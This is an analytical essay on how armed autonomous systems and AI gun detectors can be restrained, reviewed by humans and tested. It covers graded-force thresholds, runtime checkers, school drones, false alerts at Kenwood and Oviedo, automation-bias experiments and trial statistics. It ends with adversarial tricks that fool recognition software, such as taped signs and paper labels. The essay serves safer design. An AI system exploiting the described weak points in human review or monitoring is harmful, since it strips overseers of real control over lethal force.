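A graded response begins with the mildest action that might work and moves to harsher ones only if the threat continues. The table applies the expected-cost rule to four actions. All its figures are invented, including the cost of 100 for failing to stop a real attack.

| Action | Cost if the person is harmless | Share of real attacks stopped | Best above this probability of a threat |
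|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken order | 1 | 10% | 0.09 |
| Pepper spray | 10 | 40% | 0.23 |
| Physical blow | 40 | 60% | 0.60 |
| Gunshot | 100 | 90% | 0.67 |

A machine that could only shoot or do nothing would shoot when the probability that a person is dangerous is above 0.53. With the milder actions, it shoots only above 0.67, but it uses some kind of force above 0.23. Less-lethal options can therefore reduce killing while increasing the use of force. Of the people it sprays at a probability of 0.23, more than three in four would be harmless.

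A graded response fails badly if the machine treats disobedience as proof of a threat. A student who is deaf, wearing headphones or frozen with fear may ignore an order just as a gunman does. If 90% of gunmen and 50% of frightened students fail to obey, disobedience raises the probability that a person is a gunman from 23% to only 35%. That is far below the 60% at which a physical blow becomes the best choice, so a designer should require new evidence of a weapon at each step.

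### A simple checker with a veto

Nobody can test a large neural network in every situation it might operate in. In runtime assurance, engineers therefore add a much simpler program that checks each command before it takes effect. If a command would break one of a few fixed conditions, the checker blocks it and a simple backup controller takes over. American F-16 fighters carry a system of this kind that pulls the jet up when it is about to hit the ground.

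A weapon's checker could verify that the machine is inside its permitted area, that the radio link is working and that a human approved this target in the last few seconds. Engineers can test these checks far more thoroughly than they can test a vision system.

Arkin's ethical governor is the best-known published design for restraining a weapon. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon itself, and it forbids firing by default. It permits an attack only if the rules of engagement require it and no prohibition applies. It then looks for an available weapon and aiming point that would keep civilian harm acceptable, and blocks the attack if there is none. In a simulation that Arkin and two colleagues published in 2009, the governor stopped a drone from attacking fighters who had gathered in a cemetery. A companion component keeps a running score of harm beyond what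 the system had predicted. Arkin calls this score guilt, and the component disables weapons as it rises.

The governor could protect the cemetery because its data identified the site as a cemetery. If the reports about Minab are right, a governor that relied on the same outdated database would have approved the strike on the school. A checker adds little if it uses the same inputs as the system it checks, so it needs its own sensor or map. Keeping the checker simple also limits what it can protect. A short program can enforce a boundary, but recognising a surrender takes the same kind of complex vision software that made the checker necessary.

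### When locking the weapon is safe

A lost radio link, a fogged lens or conflicting sensor readings can put a machine into its safe state. For a robot that patrols a warehouse at night, that state should normally mean locking the weapon, holding position and calling a human. Suppose one in 10,000 of the robot's link failures happens during an attack it could have stopped, and that if it stayed armed without human supervision, it would shoot a harmless person in one in 1,000. If the two errors are equally bad, locking the weapon is ten times safer.

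An intruder who learns of this rule can disarm the robot by jamming its signal, so a locked robot should still sound an alarm and record what it sees. A person should have to unlock the weapon afterwards. Otherwise an intermittent signal could arm and disarm the robot several times a minute.

A warship's missile defence involves a different trade-off. A missile flying low at 300 metres a second reaches the ship 67 seconds after it appears 20 kilometres away, and could kill many of the crew. Communication links are also more likely to fail during an attack, because the enemy may jam them. Few harmless objects approach a ship that fast and low, and a system that locked itself whenever it lost contact would stop protecting the crew when they most needed it. The Phalanx gun on many warships can therefore find and shoot missiles automatically once the crew has switched it on.

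Restraint in such a system has to come mostly from the limits described earlier: when the crew switches it on, which speeds and paths count as a missile, and where friendly aircraft may fly. These limits can also fail. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that the Patriot's criteria for recognising one type of missile were too broad, that the jet's identification signal had probably failed, and that the battery lacked its full communications equipment. The case for locking the weapon when contact is lost is much stronger for objects that could be crewed aircraft than for low, fast missiles.

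### Drones against school shooters

Campus Guardian Angel's school drones combine several of these measures. The drones wait in locked boxes around a school until a teacher presses a panic button or uses an app. Human pilots in Austin then fly them through the building, so software does not decide who the attacker is. The company aims to launch the drones within five seconds, reach the attacker within 15 seconds and stop the attack within a minute.

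In Central Florida Public Media's *Three Florida school districts to test drones to protect against active shooters*, Marston describes a drone that responds in three steps. It first sounds a siren and orders the person to drop the gun and lie down. If that fails, it uses pepper spray, and then rams the person at 50 or 60 miles an hour, which Marston compares to being hit with a baseball bat. The Washington Times (2025) also lists flash-bang grenades, which stun people with noise and light.

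Ramming is less-lethal force only in a loose sense. "You probably don't die," Marston told The Colorado Sun (2026). The Sun gives the drone's weight as 2.5 pounds, and The Washington Times gives it as four to six pounds. At 60 miles an hour, a 2.5-pound drone would carry about 400 joules of energy and a six-pound drone nearly 1,000. A 40-gram beanbag round, which police also class as less-lethal, carries about 145 joules at 85 metres a second. Energy alone does not determine injury, but a drone hitting a child's head at 60 miles an hour could plausibly kill.

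The weakest step is checking whether the alarm is real. The company relies mainly on school officers and local police for this. Khristof Oborski, its director of tactical operations, told The Colorado Sun that his team also takes a "frantic and screaming" teacher as a strong sign that the attack is real.

A scream shows that the teacher believes there is a gunman, but a teacher who mistook a phone for a gun would scream too. Real attacks are also rare. Blad (2026), in *Drones to Stop School Shootings*, counted 13 school shootings with injuries or deaths by 21 May, a pace of roughly 30 a year. If each of the country's 100,000 or so public schools had one mistaken alarm a year, about one alarm in 3,000 would be real. Marston told Magill (2025), in *Pepper Spray Drones in Schools*, that staff could also check the school's cameras before launching a drone. Camera footage is better evidence because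 it doesn't depend on what the teacher believes.

It is also unclear how the rule on authorising force would work in schools without a resident officer. The Washington Times reported that only a sworn school district officer may authorise force, but Georgia planned to test the drones in schools with and without resident officers. An officer who was not at the school would depend on the pilots' video and their description of it.

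Accounts of the control link also differ. Marston told Central Florida Public Media that it is a secure channel over the internet, while Community Impact's *Boerne ISD hosts drone demonstration to respond to campus intruders* (2026) reports a network separate from the internet. Either kind of link can fail, and a drone that loses contact with its pilot half a second before ramming someone at 60 miles an hour is still 13 metres away. Software on board should therefore lock the spray and turn the drone aside without waiting for the link to return.

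### Where the pilots stand

Florida was the first state to pay for such a programme, according to LaGrone (2026), in *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus*. The state committed $557,000 to three high schools, Deltona, Boyd H. Anderson and Godby. The company had expected the systems to be running by the end of March 2026, according to The Texas Tribune's *Photos*. Deltona, which planned to install 39 drones, was the first to get the system. Roebuck (2026), in *Could drones stop a school shooter?*, described it in October as ready for remote pilots to use. Florida has approved another $564,000, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters*.

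Georgia set aside about $550,000 for a five-school pilot program that runs until June 2027. One of the schools first selected will not take part, and four others were still deciding when WABE last updated *5 Georgia high schools to begin testing drones to stop mass shootings*. In Colorado, John Adams Academy, a new charter school in Sterling Ranch, is paying for the drones itself and planned to have them when it opened on 24 August.

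No one had used the drones against a real shooter when The Philadelphia Inquirer described the three programmes. Florida plans to count violent incidents, measure response times and ask people whether they feel safer. At the national rate, its three schools together would have about one shooting in a thousand years, so these measures can't show whether the drones save lives. Von Quednow reports in *Drones are the latest buzzy tech aimed at stopping a school shooting* that Marston said tests with the FBI and others had gone well and the company had applied for grants for a larger, peer-reviewed study.

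### Objections from school-safety specialists

Critics worry most that the pilots will hit the wrong person. Kenneth Trump, president of the consultancy National School Safety and Security Services, asks how a remote pilot would tell the attacker from a school officer, an arriving police officer or a teacher fighting back. Curtis Lavarello of the School Safety Advocacy Council warns that pilots could also hit fleeing students, especially after a false alarm. Knowing the base rate of armed people does not help a pilot identify the attacker, because during a real attack many of the people with guns are police.

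Trump also points out that pepper spray spreads to bystanders, some of whom may have asthma. EFF objects that the demonstrations use stationary mannequins in controlled conditions. Neither objection proves that the drones would do more harm than a gunman left alone for several minutes. The company also argues that the drones are safer than an officer's bullets. But it is selling the system for use in crowded corridors, so it should have to show how often its pilots pick the right person there.

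The drones may also arrive too late or not at all. Michael Dorn, a school-safety consultant, told Blad that gunmen move quickly and that several teachers pressing alarms at once can obscure where the attacker is. The shooting at Antioch High School lasted 17 seconds, barely longer than the drones are meant to take to reach an attacker. The drones cannot open closed doors, and their window-breaking spikes do not work on glass with ballistic film.

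### Whether less-lethal weapons lead to more force

Axon, which makes the Taser stun gun, tried a similar idea first. In spring 2022 its ethics board voted 8–4 against a small trial of a police drone with a Taser, for use only where it might spare an officer from using a firearm. After the Uvalde school shooting that May, Axon announced a much broader plan to station such drones in schools and public places, linked to constant camera surveillance. Nine board members resigned, writing in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that the drone had "no realistic chance" of solving mass shootings. Axon paused the project the same day (Balsamo, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*, 2022).

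Barry Friedman, one of the board members who resigned, told The Record that the board unanimously understood why police might want to use less-lethal force from a distance to save lives. But it is hard to limit such force to those cases, because a weapon that seems less harmful is easier to justify using.

Research on hand-held stun guns gives that worry some support. In a trial that Barak Ariel and colleagues published in 2019, the City of London Police randomly assigned shifts to carry Tasers or not. Officers carrying Tasers rarely fired them but used force 48% more often. The researchers suggested that the sight of a weapon made encounters more aggressive. A drone hovering over a frightened student might have the same effect, though one stored in a locked box would not.

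Chicago gave Tasers to many more patrol officers in 2010. Bocar Ba and Jeffrey Grogger found in 2018 that Taser use then rose sharply and injuries to police fell, but other kinds of force initially declined little. They found no evidence that officers fired their guns less. An earlier American study by John MacDonald and colleagues found that suspects were less likely to be injured when officers used stun guns or pepper spray. That study compared only incidents in which police used force, so it could not measure how often officers used these weapons on people they would otherwise have left alone.

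These studies concern officers who carry the weapon all day, so they are an imperfect guide to a drone that flies only after an alarm. But they suggest that designers should not assume less-lethal force will replace shooting. Axon's abandoned trial had a useful rule that allowed the stun gun only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. Marston says his drones would not break up a schoolyard fight but could respond if a student pulled a knife. A school could hold the company to that limit by keeping the spray locked until an officer confirms a deadly weapon, and by publishing a record of every launch, including false alarms.

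## What human approval adds, and how it fails

Many of the safeguards described so far end with a person who reviews the machine's findings and decides whether to act. How much that person adds depends on what they can see, how long they have, and whether everyone else learns of their decision. In a false alarm at a school in Maryland, the approval step worked as planned, but armed police still confronted an unarmed student.

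On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County while waiting with friends for a ride home from football practice. Omnilert's gun detector flagged him as possibly armed. The timeline comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
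| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Four students sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers in November 2026. According to Matthews, they allege that officers drew guns, made them kneel, handcuffed them and searched them. They also allege in the complaint that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). The district did have a protocol, and the people responsible for checking the alert correctly judged it false within two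 minutes.

The protocol failed because the alert also went to people who had no role in checking it. It reached five people from the school system and ten from the police, according to The Baltimore Banner's account of an investigation by Maryland's inspector general for education. School staff outside the safety department get alerts only "for awareness". The principal opened a link in a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make a user miss the cancellation. The principal noticed the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the school grounds.

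The principal made the report 11 minutes after the cancellation, so lack of time does not explain the mistake. Officers heard about a person with a weapon, when they should have heard that software had suspected a gun and three people had looked and disagreed.

### What triggered the alert, and the question of bias

The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which was near his hip and held an object that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. According to Matthews, the object's reflective surface also contributed. Omnilert said the bag looked like a gun in the image. Allen disagreed when police showed him the image.

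Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, believes race played a part. The inspector general found that the software "did not show any bias", on the grounds that it detects objects and does not use race or gender. Like ZeroEyes' claim about skin colour, that reasoning does not rule out a higher error rate on dark-skinned hands. It also does not answer Davis's other question, whether the principal would have called the police about white students.

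One alert cannot settle either question. But the district has received thousands of alerts since 2023, and investigators could use them to compare false-alarm rates for students with light and dark skin. They would also need to know how many students in each group the cameras had filmed.

### The clarinet in Florida

Human reviewers at ZeroEyes approved a false alarm after the company's software flagged a student at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1312* dates the alert to 9 December 2025. Police heard that a man in camouflage was pointing a suspected weapon down a hallway, holding it like a shouldered rifle. The school locked down while an officer searched the classrooms.

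Dispatchers then looked at the image more closely and told the officer that the rifle might be a band instrument. It was a clarinet, and the student was wearing a military costume for a Christmas dress-up day, according to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025).

Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, denied that the company had made an error and said it was better to send police than not. He added that school and police officials want an alert if reviewers have "a fraction of a doubt". That is a very low threshold for sending an alert, which could be reasonable if false alerts did little harm.

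But an alert sent at such a low probability should not reach officers as a confirmed sighting, given how a false report of a gun affected the officers in Taylor's dispatch experiment. A company can ask reviewers either to forward every doubtful case or to confirm that a gun is present, and police need to know which the reviewers did.

Alaimo said the company hires reviewers with military or police experience because they are "very good at identifying guns". At Lawton Chiles, knowing the school calendar might have helped more. Staff at the school could have explained the camouflage, but the reviewer was elsewhere and had only the picture.

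### Too much trust and too many alarms

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy justifies. It can cause a person to act on wrong advice, or to miss a danger because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

More reliable machines can make automation bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier studies in which people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a reviewer handles 20 alerts a day and the machine is wrong once in every 1,000, the reviewer will encounter one mistake every 50 working days on average, which is too little practice to stay alert for the next.

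Frequent false alarms have the reverse effect. People who receive many alerts that require no action begin to respond slowly or not at all, which is known as alarm fatigue. Investigators of the 2022 massacre at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas, in which a gunman killed 21 people, found that frequent notifications had desensitised the staff. Poor Wi-Fi also weakened the alert system (Bruggeman, 2022, *Uvalde school's alert system hampered by poor Wi-Fi and desensitized staff*). The system was also used for notices about police activity near the school, so even accurate alerts can cause alarm fatigue if most of them require no action.

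A reviewer who expects few real guns has good reason to demand stronger evidence, as participants did in the base-rate experiment described earlier. But a tired reviewer may also stop looking carefully. That lowers sensitivity as well as raising the threshold, and the reviewer can miss a real gun.

Time pressure worsens both problems. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told The Washington Post that reviewers will lean towards calling an object a weapon if they believe seconds matter. In the simulator experiments, shorter deadlines increased both kinds of error, so hurried reviewers will probably miss more guns too.

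Military software can reduce the number of people who examine each target. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American unit using Maven needed 20 people to match a targeting cell that had required more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This may leave fewer people with the time or knowledge to notice an outdated record, as may have happened before the Minab strike.

Slower approval does not help if the approver applies a loose rule. Early reports about Lavender, software that Israel used to identify suspected fighters in Gaza, suggested that operators had only seconds to approve each target. Kahn and colleagues think that claim was probably incorrect and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If so, more time would have changed little unless commanders had also required stronger evidence.

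### Experiments on wrong advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to distinguish their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, they received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

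Participants changed 23% of the answers they received advice on. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 19% for people least familiar with AI, 29% for those with moderate familiarity, and 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while greater knowledge makes them more discerning.

However, switching is a poor measure of bias, because half of the advice was correct. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, barely better than chance. Someone who is almost guessing has good reason to take advice, even from a source that may be wrong.

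Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the original study, and examined the easier rounds in which participants could work out the answer from the picture.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Estimated chance of switching to the AI's answer when it was wrong (95% interval) | 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%) | 8.3% (4.4% to 12.1%) |

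The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. Military training may explain it, as they suggest, but the cadets also took the test three years later, when AI was much more familiar. Even 8% is a serious error rate for an approval step near a weapon. It also understates how often people who start out right give up their answer, because some participants had already made the same mistake as the AI and had no correct answer to give up.

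The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which probably exaggerates their distrust of AI. The public's figure comes from 1,592 rounds, close to the 1,560 expected for all easy rounds with AI advice (702 people, five easy rounds each, AI advice in four-ninths of them). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which people already agreed with the advice and kept their answer, which is not a rejection.

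Cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). The advice was equally likely to be right under both descriptions, so the cadets gained nothing by trusting the "tested" adviser more, although Kahn and colleagues see the difference as a sign of well-placed trust. Outside the laboratory, real test results would justify more trust, but a supplier's assurance that testing took place would not.

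Neither experiment reproduces a long shift in which almost every alert is false. The experiments also cannot show how often people miss a threat the machine failed to flag, because participants could change their answers only after receiving advice.

### The Patriot and the Vincennes

In separate accidents in 2003, American Patriot missiles shot down the British Tornado described in the previous section and a US Navy jet, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. The practice of defaulting to automated settings made the failures worse.

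The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. The crew's approval added little protection because they had no separate source of information and weren't in the habit of doubting the system.

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a military aircraft, even though the ship's data were correct, and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this. The US Navy's investigation gives a more complicated account. The recorded data showed the plane climbing and transmitting a civilian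 code, but crew members reported that it was descending and transmitting a military one. The investigators attributed these errors to stress and the expectation of an attack.

Telling crews to distrust machines in general might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have saved the airliner. Each crew needed a way to check the specific information that made the aircraft look hostile. On the Vincennes, a second person reading the altitude aloud from the display could have revealed that the airliner was climbing.

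### How often reviewers correct the machine

Supporters of human approval can point to figures from Baltimore County, where Omnilert's software would have been unusable without review. Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, according to Matthews. Of the alerts that reached the school system between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. If both rates apply to the same period, about 400 of every 10,000 flagged objects reached the district, and fewer than four required police.

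The detector's false-alarm rate is unclear. The lawsuit treats the 1% figure as proof that more than 99% of the alerts were false, but Matthews points out that some involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. The figures also show only part of the reviewers' performance, because nobody has reported how many real guns they dismissed.

Human review can remove most false alerts and still leave more false alerts than real ones. Suppose 1% of alerts show a real gun, and a reviewer confirms 95% of those alerts and 4% of the rest. Out of 10,000 alerts, the reviewer confirms 95 that show real guns and 396 that show harmless objects, so about one confirmed alert in five is real. That is far better than one in 100, but officers who hear "a human has confirmed it" will probably assume the odds are much higher.

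### Conditions for effective approval

**Independent evidence.** If a second reviewer in this example were equally accurate but made unrelated errors, about 90 real guns and 16 harmless objects would remain, so 85% of the confirmed alerts would be real. If the second reviewer looked at the same enlarged picture and made the same mistakes, the share would stay at 20%. A call to the school's front office or a view from another camera would therefore help more than a second review of the same frame.

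Reviewers can also record their own judgement before they see the machine's. According to Kahn and colleagues, research on automation bias supports designs that make people verify advice independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

A reviewer needs enough time to decide, and until they answer, the machine should treat their silence as a refusal and hold fire. If it fired unless someone objected, a distracted reviewer would approve the strike by default. When waiting is too dangerous, as with a missile approaching a ship, the system has to be restrained by limits set beforehand.

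**Displayed uncertainty.** According to the lawsuit, the software gave a 90% probability that Allen had a gun. A reviewer needs to know how often objects with that score turn out to be guns, and neither Omnilert nor the district appears to have published that rate. If most of the forwarded alerts had scores near 90%, the scores were badly calibrated. The screen could show how often similar alerts were correct beside the picture, and the message to police could include the same figure.

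**Authority to refuse.** A reviewer who expects blame for a missed gun but none for a false alert will approve almost anything. Employers should assess reviewers on both errors and protect those who refuse in good faith. Reviewers also need training. Baltimore County said it had trained administrators in person before activating Omnilert, but the inspector general could not verify this because the district provided no attendance logs.

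A cancellation should reach everyone who received the alert. At Kenwood, the cancellation arrived as a separate text message while the original alert stayed open on the principal's phone. The inspector general recommended that staff use Omnilert's app, so that everyone sees alerts in the same format, and that the district reconsider how many people receive them. If 15 recipients each had an independent 2% chance of missing a cancellation, there would be a 26% chance that at least one missed it.

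A safer design would replace the picture with a cancellation notice and stop anyone from forwarding the old version. Alerts should also expire. The principal reported one that was 13 minutes old, long enough for a real gunman to have moved or for the police to have cleared the area. Approval to use a weapon should expire too, because a drone that loses its link after being approved cannot receive a withdrawal.

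### Commanding many machines at once

These conditions are hard to meet when one person supervises many robots. If 50 drones each ask for approval every ten minutes, the operator has 12 seconds per request. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that close human control assumes machines with little autonomy and leads to micromanagement. It proposes that humans command robots roughly as officers command subordinates. They would set the purpose, the constraints and the acceptable risk, then leave the machine to carry out the task.

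This describes more accurately what one operator of 50 drones can do, and it puts human judgement where there is time to use it. But this style of command depends on subordinates who understand the purpose of an order and notice when the order no longer fits. When an instruction could have meant several objects, the robot planners tested in *The Yes-Man Syndrome* usually picked one without asking. Orders given in advance also cannot correct a mistake about a particular person. At Kenwood, someone had to look at the picture of Allen's hand to see that he was not holding a gun.

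## Testing whether a system holds fire when it should

Evaluators can test an armed robot with scenes borrowed from the human experiments. On a closed street, a man reaches into his jacket, pulls something out and points it at the robot. The object is a phone in half of the scenes and a replica gun in the other half. A recorder replaces the robot's weapon and logs when and where the robot would have fired. Before each scene, the robot receives a report that the man has a gun, a report that he has a phone, or no report. Only some of the reports are true.

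The same actor should make the same movement with both objects, and actors of every skin tone should play every version. The Spokane simulator experiment lacked this matching, so its result on race is hard to interpret.

Two objects and three kinds of report make six versions of the scene. Adding three levels of light, two kinds of clothing, three skin tones and three distances brings the total to 324. Testers can cover every pair of conditions, such as dark skin in poor light, with 18 well-chosen combinations, but they could miss a fault that appears only when three conditions coincide. Real scenes also vary in weather, terrain, bystanders and enemy actions, which could easily combine in billions or trillions of ways, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025).

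Some test scenes should be ones that software would get wrong if it only recognised guns, such as a plain-clothes officer with a pistol, a boy with a toy gun, or a soldier who raises his hands with a rifle still slung over his shoulder. A military test could also give the system an old database entry that lists a school as a barracks. The actors need to move and respond to orders, unlike the stationary mannequins in the school-drone demonstrations.

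### What to measure

Testers should record the probability the machine states in each scene as well as whether it fires. They can then calculate what it would have done at other thresholds. The main measures are:

- false alarms and misses at each firing threshold, counted separately
- the error rate at each share of cases that the machine decides without asking for help
- calibration, especially among cases above the firing threshold
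- the time from the object's first appearance to a decision
- the change in the stated probability after a false report
- differences in any of these between groups of people

A machine that defers its hardest cases has a lower error rate on the cases it decides, so that rate means little without the share of cases decided. The table shows this for a machine with a d′ of 3 that faces equal numbers of armed and harmless people. It defers when the evidence falls in a band around the midpoint, and the band widens from row to row.

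| Share of cases the machine decides | Errors among those cases |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6.7% |
| 86% | 2.6% |
| 70% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 0.3% |

A supplier could advertise the 0.3% without mentioning that the machine referred half of the cases to a human. Testers should also score the outcomes of those cases, counting a miss if a gunman shoots someone while the machine waits for an answer.

Testers can catch lucky guesses by checking when the system fired. If it fires at an armed man before his gun is visible, it has stopped a real threat, but it would also have shot a man reaching for a phone, so testers should count the shot as a failure.

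A report of a gun should somewhat raise the probability the system assigns to a gun being present, but that probability should fall once a phone comes into view. A system that still outputs 90% with the phone in plain sight is relying on the report instead of the camera.

A low average error rate can hide frequent errors in the cases that matter most. Suppose a test includes 9,900 people who walk past with empty hands and 100 who pull out a phone at night after a false report of a gun. If the system shoots 50 of those 100 and nobody else, its false-alarm rate is only 0.5% overall, but 50% in the scene most likely to end in a wrongful shooting. Testers should publish the error rate for each kind of scene.

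A machine that never fires would pass any test that counted only false alarms. The Pentagon's main policy on these weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), rules out this way of meeting its requirements. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, not as "never engaging targets". A machine that always defers would also avoid false alarms, which is another reason to report how many cases it decides itself.

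### How many clean trials are enough

A machine can make many correct decisions in a row and still have a dangerous error rate. If it wrongly fires in a fraction p of harmless scenes, its chance of making no errors in n independent harmless scenes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n trials without an error, testers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n.

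Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without an error, and showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. A single error raises the number of trials needed by more than half.

| Wrongful shots in the test | Trials to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Trials to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 470,000 |
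| 2 | 6,300 | 630,000 |

If a crew needs five minutes to stage each scene, 3,000 scenes take 250 hours and 300,000 take 25,000 hours, or about 12 years of 40-hour weeks. All of these scenes involve harmless people, so measuring how often the system misses real threats requires additional scenes that include them.

A test that allows no errors in 3,000 scenes is hard to pass. A machine that wrongly fires in one scene in 3,000 has a third of the error rate allowed by a limit of 1 in 1,000, but only a 37% chance of passing. If it fails, its supplier will be tempted to adjust the software and try again. A machine that only just meets the limit has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt, and about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A buyer should therefore ask for the results of every attempt.

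Whether a rate of 1 in 1,000 is acceptable is a legal question, but at the entrance described earlier, where 500 people pass every hour, it would mean a wrongful shot every two hours. Even a rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean one every 200 hours.

Testers need fewer trials if they stage only difficult scenes. Suppose one passer-by in 1,000 pulls out a phone in a way that looks threatening. If 3,000 trials without a wrongful shot show that the machine wrongly fires in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such scenes, then these scenes lead to fewer than one wrongful shot per million passers-by. This works only if testers know how common the difficult scenes are and have separate evidence that the machine is safe with everyone else.

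Differences between groups are even harder to measure. If a machine wrongly fires at 4% of people with dark skin and 2% of people with light skin, testers need about 1,140 scenes per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 2 and 1 in 10,000, they need about 235,000 per group. They can learn more from fewer scenes by comparing the threat probabilities the machine outputs. If it consistently rates the same gesture as more threatening when the hand is dark-skinned, testers can detect the bias before it causes the machine to fire.

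### Repeated and simulated trials

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent. If software always gives the same answer to the same recording, replaying that recording adds no evidence. Restaging a scene with the same actor on the same street adds a little, because the light and movement vary slightly.

If testers repeat each scene m times and the results of the repeats have a correlation of ρ, then n trials are worth about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, by a formula from survey statistics. For example, 3,000 trials made up of 30 scenes staged 100 times each, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth about 59 independent trials. If the system made no errors, these trials would show only that its error rate is below about 5%, while 3,000 independent trials would show that it is below about 0.1%.

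A simulator can produce millions of scenes overnight, but they all share the simulator's mistakes. If its virtual camera never fogs up, simulated trials can't show what the machine does when a real camera fogs up. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, realistic tests routinely reveal new ways that systems can fail, and testers need to check simulations against live data. Testers could run a few hundred scenes both live and in the simulator and see how often the machine's decisions match.

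Simulators are better at finding faults than at showing that none exist. Software can search for small changes to a simulated scene that flip the system's decision, such as moving a street lamp by a metre, and testers can then stage those scenes with actors. Failures found this way can't be used to estimate an error rate, because the search targets the hardest cases.

### Unfamiliar conditions

A machine that performs well in a test may later meet conditions that the test didn't include. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the predictability problem, meaning that people have only limited certainty about how such a weapon will behave once deployed. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives the example of an October 2020 video demonstration in which a sensor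 company executive boasted that the company's targeting software could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the same video, the software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets.

Arthur Holland Michel of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research has said that soldiers who act on a machine's faulty assessment would not necessarily know it was faulty, and might have no time to check. If a test has shown that the software confuses people with trees, soldiers can watch for that mistake, but they have no warning of faults the test missed.

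Testers can simulate unexpected situations by keeping entire types of conditions secret from developers. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires testers to keep a set of test data that developers never see, including both familiar examples and ones unlike the training data. For an armed robot, the unfamiliar examples could be snow, smoke, a carnival or a crowd with umbrellas.

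The machine should detect when a scene is unfamiliar and decide a smaller share of the cases in it. It does not have to classify everything correctly in such scenes. A machine that decides 90% of cases on a clear day and still decides 90% in thick smoke is probably guessing. Testers should also fog the lens, freeze the picture and cut the radio link during a scene, then check that the machine enters its safe state.

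Careful analysis can find faults before any trial begins. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a team of experts who examined plans to flight-test an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the compulsory safety reviews. The team looked at how commands could go wrong, for example by coming too late or not at all, and found another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. One problem was that the procedures for handing control between the human and the software were sometimes ambiguous, which would be especially dangerous in a machine that relies on deferring to a human.

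### Opponents who try to deceive the machine

People will also try to fool the machine. An attacker may disguise a gun as something harmless, or make a harmless person look like a threat so that the machine kills a civilian. Popular Science describes researchers who put tape on a speed limit sign so that the 3 in "35" looked more like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated to 85 miles an hour. In another experiment, object-recognition software mistook an apple for an iPod after researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on it.

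The 3/n rule bounds how often a machine fails in scenes drawn at random. It gives no protection against an opponent who looks for the one scene in a million that causes a failure and then uses it every time. A machine could pass 300,000 random trials and still fail whenever someone wears a certain printed shirt.

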